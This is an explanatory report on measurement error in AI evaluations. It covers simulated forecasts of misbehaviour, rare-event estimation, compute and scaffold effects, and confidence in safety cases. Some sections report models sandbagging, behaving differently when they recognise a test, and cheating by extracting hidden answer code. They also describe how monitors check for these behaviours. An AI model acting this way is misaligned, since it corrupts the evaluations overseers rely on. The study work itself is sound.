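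Williams and colleagues looked for the cause of the errors by having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the actual rates, so any difference comes from the simulated environment. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies in the previous model's conversations to measure the effect of changes in what users said. That effect never exceeded a factor of about 2.5. The biggest errors came from the environment. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it.

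A simpler forecast assumes that each rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate, but their results don't support this. The simulation had the smaller error in 11 of 20 categories and did no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but evaluators don't know in advance which categories those will be.

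The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past. Across three releases, there were 13 large changes in disallowed content. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 correctly, and the existing tests predicted 7.

OpenAI's description of the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered needs some qualification. The team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. On 20 April, after the release, it replaced them with forecasts from an improved simulation, though nobody on the team had yet looked at the actual rates. The team corrected two errors after seeing the results. The p-value for the comparison with OpenAI's existing tests was 0.13 with the original forecasts, 0.006 with the replacements and 0.047 after the corrections. The paper says that the last p-value should not count as confirmation.

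Simulation is a form of direct sampling, so it can miss behaviours that are rare relative to the size of the sample. OpenAI says simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would occur about 50 times in a day of 10 million messages, but a sample of 200,000 messages would have a 37% chance of missing it completely.

The bound is weaker when evaluators don't know what kind of failure to look for. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that their search would catch anything that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. Keeping the total chance of missing one below 5% means that each kind can have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. This requires an expected count of about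 20, so the bound is 20/n, or about 1 in 35,000, instead of 3/n. The main evidence that the search works is that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was relatively common.

Real conversations also give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. When asked to identify evaluations, GPT-5.2 flagged almost all of the conventional tests, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

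Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast from WildChat was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because each step can depend on files and websites that have since changed, so the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original files and records of past tool use, its imitation was realistic enough that a model asked to pick the real version chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time.

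### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Two papers from July and September 2026 estimate a small probability by splitting it into larger ones. A probability of one in a million, for example, is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. The method requires a score for how close each output came to failing, not just whether it failed.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive responses. They generate 1,000 artificial prompts and keep the 100 with the most severe responses. They then make small random changes to those prompts, rejecting any change that makes the response less severe than the least severe of the original 100, until they have 1,000 prompts again. These represent the worst tenth of all prompts. Repeating the selection and changes gives the worst hundredth,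 then the worst thousandth, and so on.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers set the target at 20,000 tokens. After they narrowed the prompts three times, about a third of the responses reached the target, which gives an estimated rate of 0.1³ × 0.335, or 0.034%. The estimate took 3,700 responses. Direct sampling with the same number would have produced only about one failure. The method uses only the model's responses, so it also works on models whose weights are private.

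Eshra and colleagues checked the method against direct sampling in four set-ups, with five runs in each. In all four, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about the method's accuracy at rates much lower than those they could check.

The estimates apply only to the artificial prompts, which the researchers build from the vocabulary of a second language model. The result can depend heavily on the choice of second model. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, for example, wrote overlong responses to 55% of one set of prompts and 0.9% of another. Researchers can use such figures to compare models on the same prompts, but not to predict how often users will see the behaviour.

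*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests estimators at much lower rates, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. This is possible because the models are tiny, with one to four layers, and the event is simple, in that a particular token is the model's top choice after a random input. Earlier researchers had measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion samples per input distribution. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in a sample of that size, so its measured rate has a standard error of 48% of the rate itself.

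Importance sampling over inputs often found no cases of the rarest events and gave an estimate of zero. An existing method called QLD, which recombines parts of the model's internal activations as if they were independent, avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's method, which works in stages on the activations, was less biased than QLD, but its errors varied more from one event to another.

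Which method is better depends on the cost of an underestimate. Parulekar and Liu score an estimate p of a true rate q with

loss = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the penalty for estimates that are too low. An estimate ten times too low is penalized about as heavily as one ten times too high at α = 1.5, and nearly five times as heavily at α = 2. The staged method beat QLD on two of the three models at α = 1.5 and tied on the third, but QLD did better at α = 2 because its estimates were rarely too low. A developer who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real danger could reasonably prefer QLD, even though it is more biased.

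## Tests that understate what a model can do

Solving a hard problem without cheating or guessing shows that a model has the ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks it, because the model may just have had a poor prompt, too few tools or too little computing time. Capability scores therefore tend to be too low, and an error bar that extends equally far in both directions doesn't show this. A faulty connection to the model can also lower a score, as can *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

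### Larger computing budgets

At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of larger compute budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with ten attempts per task. A model could submit many answers in one attempt, and in half of the attempts it learned whether each answer was right.

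The table gives the average gain over the largest budget that published evaluations typically use. The last column shows this gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
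| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench scores rose little because the budget increased by only 37%. They grew almost as fast per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath scores did, and all six models were still improving when the budget ran out. The FrontierMath growth rate is very imprecise because it comes from 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

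These scores count an attempt as a success if any submitted answer was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. This rule makes sense for hacking, where the attacker can see whether an attack worked, but it overstates how useful a model is to someone who can't check its answers.

The token budget has a large effect on the results of hacking tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, because the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, according to AISI.

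AISI estimates that an agent needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens for a task that takes a person 10 times as long. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, so it understates the abilities of the newest, most capable models most. For models from the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget, which an increase of that size would shorten to 2.9 months.

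Neither study trained the models further on similar tasks, which is another form of elicitation. Their results give no upper bound on how much such training could improve performance.

### Scaffolds and faulty connections

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from the GAIA benchmark, with five models and three attempts per question. One scaffold was a simple loop of reasoning and acting, another made the model write a plan first, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

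On the harder questions, the best of the three scaffolds beat the worst by 28 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and by 6 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models, but the results did not support this. Chance contributes to both gaps, because the highest score minus the lowest can never be negative. One scaffold, the simple loop, also used a different web tool, so scaffold structure may not explain the whole difference.

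A software defect stopped about a fifth of Opus's attempts at the harder questions with the two more structured scaffolds. Counting those attempts as failures would have halved the Opus gap, from 28 points to 14. If a model succeeds in 75% of the attempts it finishes but a fifth of all attempts crash, counting the crashes as failures lowers its score to 60%, however many attempts the evaluators make. Excluding the crashes corrects the score only if they are unrelated to the difficulty of the questions.

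The effort that evaluators put into a scaffold can matter as much as its design. Starace cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. For its original time-horizon paper, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others. It described the resulting horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

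### Writing a one-sided allowance

Suppose a model scores 60% with a budget of 10 million tokens, and the sampling interval runs from 55% to 65%. (This example and others without a named source are hypothetical.) To find out whether the score is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues calculate

growth at the limit = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

They treat growth below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens as weak. If the model scored 57% at 5 million tokens and 60% at 10 million, its score grew by about 10 points per tenfold increase (3/0.301). A budget of 100 million tokens might then raise the score to 70%.

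An evaluator who wants to know what the model could do with 100 million tokens should add those 10 points only at the upper end. If the sampling interval runs from L to U, and better elicitation would add between 0 and g points, the range is

L to U + g

Here the range is 55% to 75%. If g really is an upper limit, this range contains the target at least as often as the original interval contained the score it was meant to capture. Combining the 10 points with the sampling error in the usual symmetric way would give 60% ± 11 points, or 49% to 71%, which leaves out plausible high scores and includes low ones that there is no reason to expect.

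An evaluator who considers every gain from 0 to 10 points equally likely can instead raise the estimate to 65%. The gain then has a standard deviation of 10/√12 = 2.9 points, and the combined 95% interval is about 57% to 73%. Both versions account only for the larger budget, not for better prompts and tools. If the evaluator can't defend any upper limit on what those would add, it is more accurate to report "at least 55%".

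A lopsided interval doesn't necessarily allow for a test understating what a model can do. AISI's intervals for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 extend much further up than down because both models solved nearly all of the longest hacking tasks. AISI bootstrapped those intervals at a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, so they don't account for how the models might perform with larger budgets.

### METR's checks for underestimation

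METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 is an early example of an evaluator checking whether its own estimate might be too low. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained and tested the model. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming.

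In November 2025, METR applied similar checks to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published more of the numbers. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which gave an estimated 50% horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for METR's scaffold. When OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version being tested, METR collected new results.

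METR then read failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required tools the agent lacked. It also checked how much its treatment of cheating affected the results.

| Treatment | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 2 hours 42 minutes | 1.25 to 5.8 hours |
| Without the seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes | |
| Cheating counted as success | About 3 hours 48 minutes | Upper end about 10 hours |
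| Both changes | About 5 hours 15 minutes | 2 to 17.4 hours |

Both changes can only raise the estimate, so the last row allows for error in only one direction. METR acknowledges that reviewing only failed runs is "highly biased", since it can't find tasks that the model passed undeservedly. Removing the seven tasks raised the horizons of both GPT-5 and the newer model by about 28%, so the faults barely affected the comparison between them.

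METR added a margin for future models as well. It extrapolated the trend from OpenAI's models, assumed that the company might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. The result was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which METR rounded up to a ceiling of 20 hours to allow for other ways of extrapolating. (Margins around decision thresholds raise further questions.)

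METR's check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, was weaker. AISI has found that models can sometimes do this when told to, though that finding doesn't establish that they do so unprompted. METR sampled reasoning from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, including 31 runs on machine-learning research tasks, and an AI monitor and human reviewers found no sandbagging. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. If the 31 runs were independent, finding nothing rules out only rates above about 12%, and only for sandbagging that shows up in the written reasoning. METR calls its evidence weak and relied partly on OpenAI's assurances, which it did not verify.

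### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a capability test could underperform on purpose. One that recognises a safety test could behave better than it does in real use, which would make it look safer than it is.

It is difficult to measure how often models recognize that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) reports AISI's comparison of two Anthropic models. When AISI asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. An evaluator who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that recognition had become rarer. Answers to direct questions aren't conclusive either, because the question may suggest to the model that it was being tested.

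Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it treated a prompt as a test, but not to mention tests in its reasoning. They tried to predict whether the sign would appear from the model's internal activations. None of the three families of methods worked reliably, even though the model responded mainly to obvious cues, such as the format of an exam question.

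The measured effect of test awareness on a model's behaviour ranges from very small to substantial. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several of these findings. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness of being tested had a limited causal effect on the benchmark behaviour of open-weight reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about a possible test reduced covert actions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then took more misaligned actions in some scenarios.

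The effect can also go the other way. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the effect's size and direction differed between models. A model may try to pass the test, or it may comply more readily with a harmful request because no real harm seems possible. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the Qwen3-32B model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its boundaries.

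Let r be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, b₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and b₀ its rate in the others. If b₀ is also its rate in real use, then

error in the measured rate = r(b₁ − b₀)

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested (b₀) and 2% of the time when it does (b₁). If it recognises 2.3% of tests (r), the measured rate is 9.8%, which is nearly right. If r is 45.5%, the measured rate is 6.4%. If recognition instead raises misbehaviour to 18%, the same r gives 13.6%. Evaluators therefore need to know r and whether recognition raises or lowers misbehaviour before they can correct the result or even decide which way to extend the interval.

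Comparing runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't won't reliably estimate b₁ − b₀, because prompts that look like tests may also contain more blatant requests. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding or deleting statements of awareness in the model's reasoning, but the model may still treat the prompt as a test after a statement is deleted.

### METR's developer trials

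Studies of people who use AI can also understate its benefits, if the people or tasks that benefit most are missing. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran METR's first trial on this question. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and random assignment determined whether they could use AI on each one. The effect is

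average time with AI / average time without AI − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the results of both:

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
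| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a speedup, but their confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because more developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. For the same reason, 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the problem.

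Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens only after developers have chosen which tasks to submit. Suppose every task takes an hour without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 60% on the rest. The overall saving is 22.5%, but if developers submit only the first kind, the measured saving will be 10%. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI. If those were the slowest tasks, the measured average time without AI would be too low, and the trial would understate the speedup further.

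The argument assumes developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since its participants misjudged even the direction of the average effect. If developers' expectations were unrelated to the real savings, holding back the tasks they considered most promising wouldn't bias the result. But developers could be too optimistic about every task and still be right about which ones benefit more. METR calls its estimates a likely lower bound but considers the data only very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown. It also distrusts the recorded times of developers who ran several agents at once, and that error could go in either direction.

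### Errors that make a score too high

Cheating can cause a much larger error than weak elicitation. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40 hours) when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success instead of failure had changed the estimate by a factor of only 1.4.

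METR considers none of Sol's three figures robust. Other benchmarks and the long-term trend convinced METR that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, so adjusting the estimate upward to 270 hours would have been misleading.

Memorised questions also inflate a score. This problem, called *contamination*, arises when a model's training data include a test's questions or answers. If a model has memorised a share m of the questions and would otherwise solve a share a of them, contamination adds

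m(1 − a)

Memorising the answers to 10% of the questions adds 5 points for a model that would otherwise score 50%, but only 1 point for one that would score 90%. The GAIA questions that Starace used have public answers, which the models may have memorised. He planned a check on questions with private answers but did not carry it out. The scores with every scaffold could therefore be too high, even if the weaker scaffolds held the models back.

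An evaluator who suspects both kinds of error needs separate allowances for them. If contamination could have added up to c points and better elicitation could add up to g, the range becomes

L − c to U + g

In the earlier example, with c = 4 and g = 10, the range is 51% to 75%. The evaluator should not cancel 4 points of c against 4 points of g, because both are upper limits and either error could be zero.

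Whether an estimate is likely to be too high or too low also depends on what it is meant to measure. METR treats its horizons as rough upper bounds on what agents can do in real work, because agents that solved hour-long programming tasks also made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. The estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could therefore be too low for the model's best performance on METR's tasks and too high for the work it can complete in an ordinary office.

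## When a small error term can be dropped

No evaluator can measure every error in a score, so every published estimate leaves some out. An evaluator can safely drop an error term if no plausible value of it would change the claim the estimate supports. "Plausible" means any value that the evidence hasn't ruled out, and for an error that nobody has measured, that range can be wide. (Examples without a named source are hypothetical.)

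Whether a small error term can be dropped depends on the claim. Anthropic found that five times the memory raised one model's SWE-bench score by 1.54 points. If a model scores 80%, an error of that size can't overturn the claim that it solves more than half the problems, but it could reverse a 1-point lead over a competitor. Similarly, in analytical chemistry, Eurachem's *Setting and using Target Uncertainty in Chemical Measurement* (2015) derives the acceptable uncertainty from the smallest difference or trend the analyst must be able to distinguish.

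Evaluators also need to check the combined effect of all the dropped terms. Suppose a model scores 5 points above the minimum that a claim requires, and ten separate biases could each have raised the score by up to 1 point. Each bias alone is too small to overturn the claim, but together they could have raised the score by up to 10 points, which is twice the margin.

### How errors add up

For two errors x and y, the square of the total is x² + y² + 2xy. If the errors are random and independent and each averages zero, the 2xy term also averages zero, because the errors have opposite signs as often as the same sign. The typical total is therefore √(x² + y²), where x and y are now the standard errors.

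When errors are combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, small ones add little to the total. An error half the size of the largest raises the total by 12%, one a third the size raises it by about 5% (√(1 + 1/9) = 1.05), and one a tenth the size raises it by 0.5%. But ten errors that are each a third the size of the largest raise it by 45% (√(1 + 10/9) = 1.45), so dropping all ten would make the interval far too narrow.

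Dropping a small error term understates the total error by more when that term is positively correlated with the largest one. An error a third the size of the largest widens the total by 5% if the two are uncorrelated, 20% if their correlation is 0.5, and 33% if they always move together.

Biases in the same direction add up without being squared first. Ten biases, each a third the size of the largest random error, add up to 3.3 times that error. If each bias were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, their typical total would be 1.05 times the largest random error. Evaluators therefore need to know whether the biases they drop are in the same direction. A poor prompt, a missing tool and a small computing budget all tend to lower a capability score, so they are bad candidates for dropping as a group.

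### A small bias in a large test

If an estimate has a bias b and a standard error s, its 95% interval contains the true value with probability

Φ(1.96 − b/s) − Φ(−1.96 − b/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. The table applies this to a score near 80% with a bias of 1 point.

| Questions | Standard error | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
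| 100 | 4 points | 94% |
| 400 | 2 points | 92% |
| 1,600 | 1 point | 83% |
| 6,400 | 0.5 points | 48% |
| 25,600 | 0.25 points | 2% |

With 100 questions, the bias has almost no effect on how often the interval contains the true value, and the evaluators would be unlikely to notice it, but with 6,400 questions the interval misses the true value more often than not. Coverage stays at about 94% if the bias is below a third of the standard error, and falls to about 90% if the bias is two thirds of it.

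A bias small enough to ignore in one evaluation can matter when someone later combines the results of several. Suppose 16 teams each test a model on 400 different questions with the same slightly lenient grader. Each team's interval has 92% coverage, but an interval from the pooled 6,400 questions has only 48%.

If the evaluators know only that the bias is at most 1 point in either direction, they can widen the interval by 1 point at each end, as with the allowances for weak elicitation and contamination. With 6,400 questions, this roughly doubles the interval, from ±1 point to ±2. Collecting more questions would then help very little, because the added point would remain.

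### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent has to complete 50 steps and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all 50 right is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. With 98% reliability per step, the chance falls to 36%. The one-point change has such a large effect because it doubles the error rate per step, from 1% to 2%.

A measurement of step reliability that looks precise can leave the success rate on a long task very uncertain. If evaluators check 500 steps and find five errors, the Wilson interval for the error rate is 0.4% to 2.3%. Over 50 independent steps, those error rates imply success rates from 81% down to 31%.

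*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) looks at the same relationship from the other direction. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = log s / log p

For a 50% chance of success, the task length H is 69 steps if each step is 99% reliable and 693 steps if each is 99.9% reliable. A gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps can therefore mean a tenfold increase in the length of task a model can finish.

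All these figures assume that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. Suppose each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being right, but errors are not independent. The chance that all 50 are right can then be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors ever occur in the same run, to 99%, if the errors all occur in the same runs.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested the independence assumption on agents that operate software services. The agents attempted subtasks singly and in chains of up to 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks. If subtask failures were independent, it would pass 35% of the chains of 20, but it passed 72.7%. The 90% interval, 45.5% to 90.9%, is wide because the chains come from only 11 simulated environments, but it excludes 35%. Across all 19 models, on nine of the environments, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

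Part of this gap comes from the grading. On a chain, the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier results that later steps depend on, so an agent can pass despite a mistake that would have made it fail a subtask graded separately. The paper's other explanation is correlation between subtasks, since a model that succeeds at the early subtasks in an environment tends to succeed at the later ones.

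Other evidence indicates that long tasks can be harder than their early steps suggest. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. The first error usually came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. Later steps may have counted as wrong because they built on that error, so the decline doesn't prove that length itself makes agents worse. An evaluator who extrapolated from the first third would still overestimate accuracy on the rest of the run.

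*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a random subset of steps to estimate the error rate per step in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The rate barely changed as the number of disks grew. The steps in that puzzle are much alike, which is rarely true of office work or programming.

An agent's ability to correct its errors can matter more than how often it makes them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model in which an agent makes an error with some probability at each step, and may then correct it or fail because of it. Suppose the agent makes an error on 3% of steps, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of ending the run. If the agent has a 45% chance per step of correcting an error, about one error in ten ends the run. If the chance of correction is 5%, half of the errors do.

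*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that independent compounding is a useful baseline but not a confirmed law, and that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong. An evaluator who needs a success rate for 50-step tasks should therefore test 50-step tasks. A rate calculated from single steps could be too high or too low by more than any sampling interval would show.

### When the argument may be wrong

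An estimate can also be wrong because the reasoning behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider scientific reports that give a very low probability of a catastrophe. Such a report gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

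P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is unsound, and the risk in that case is 1%. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.99 in a million to the total risk, and the case where it is unsound adds 100 in a million. The total is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term, which the report left out.

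The formula is a basic law of probability, so any dispute has to be about the numbers. Ord and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that serious arguments are often unsound. A statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may be less prone to error than applied ones.

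They also examine a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. The analysis put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk.

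That argument did have a flaw. It counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom published a correction when the collider had been running for five years. Their revised estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than before. The case supports the claim that experts overlook serious flaws, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

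Analysts should use the same definition of "unsound" when estimating P(not A) and P(X | not A). If it covers every error, P(not A) is high, but P(X | not A) is low because most errors are harmless. If it covers only errors that invalidate the conclusion, P(not A) is lower and P(X | not A) is higher. An analyst who bases P(not A) on the frequency of all errors, but P(X | not A) only on errors that invalidate the conclusion, will overstate the risk.

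P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is unsound, is the hardest number to defend because it has to be estimated from the remaining evidence, which may be very little. For the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator at CERN near Geneva, Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" of this probability, so they ask how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, P(X) must be below about 1.5 in ten million. With a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument is unsound, P(X | not A) must be below 0.15%.

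Ord and colleagues think it is too bold to assume such a low value without a substantive argument. But a higher value also needs an argument, because describing a disaster isn't evidence that it could happen. They make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Nobody can rule out that doing so would destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world.

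More uncertainty about an argument could also lower the estimated risk, but when the estimate is close to zero, nearly every alternative is higher. The same term hardly affects a moderate estimate. If the report had put the risk at 10% instead of one in a million, the two 1% figures would have lowered it only to 9.9%.

### Whether guesses are good enough

Even if the formula is right, its last two numbers are usually guesses. The next table shows how much the choice of guess matters when the reported risk is one in a million.

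| Chance the argument is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 in 990,000 |

The guesses show what someone has to believe to keep the original figure, but they can't establish that the risk is one in ten thousand, since equally sincere people could choose different rows. Dropping the term removes no more than 10% of the total only if the product of the two numbers is below about one in ten million. In the last row the product is one in a hundred million, so the term can be dropped.

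The legal scholar Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, argues that uncertainty can make such numbers "mostly meaningless". He wants courts to ask instead who made the safety argument, whether their careers depended on the result, and how many judgement calls it required. He also describes how claims about the Large Hadron Collider's safety became stronger from one document to the next. The physicists' paper found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. A CERN safety report that relied on the paper said black holes "present no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then described the report as "proof" of safety.

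*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses risks from AI, replies that imprecise and contested expert figures are unavoidable when doing nothing is also an option. Johnson's questions are useful even to someone who accepts this. A long argument by people with a stake in the result should get a higher P(not A) than a short one by outsiders, and the formula shows whether the difference affects the decision.

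A separate argument for the same conclusion can shrink the error term. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being unsound, both are unsound only one time in 10,000. If the risk is 1% when both are unsound, the overall risk in the example falls from about 100 in a million to 2 in a million. But if both arguments rely on the same assumption, and it has a 0.5% chance of being false, both are unsound at least 0.5% of the time, and the overall risk can't fall below about 50 in a million.

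Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. In their example, a report gives a risk of one in a billion, and they revise it to one in a million. If there were a 90% chance that their reasoning was wrong and the report should be taken at face value, the weighted average would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Confidence in AI safety cases

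A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, any of which could be wrong. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how much confidence the main claim deserves.

They took one part of a safety case about cyberattacks. It claims that a company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires the company to detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within five more and shut down the model within another. Barrett and colleagues gave these three claims illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and added four supporting assumptions about the reasoning, for seven components in all. They combined them in two ways:

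sum of doubts: confidence ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts about each component)

product: confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

Summing the doubts gave a confidence of zero, and multiplying the confidences gave 0.2. To reach 95% overall, each of the seven components would need a confidence of about 99.3% by either method. With 100 components, each would need about 99.95%. Even a 1% doubt in each component is too large to drop, because seven of them lower overall confidence to 93%.

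Barrett and colleagues warn that the product assumes independence, which may fail because the same budget and staff may support detection, updating and shutdown. They say the same of the sum of doubts, but the lower bound it gives holds however the doubts are related. Both methods also give more thorough cases lower totals, because each extra claim with any doubt reduces the result. A developer could therefore raise the result by leaving a necessary assumption unstated, even though this would make the case worse.

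The probabilities for individual claims are guesses too. Barrett and colleagues propose to produce them with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and revise them after considering one another's reasons. Their version uses language models in place of the experts, which makes the process easier to repeat and inspect. But a repeatable process can still give inaccurate answers, and models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

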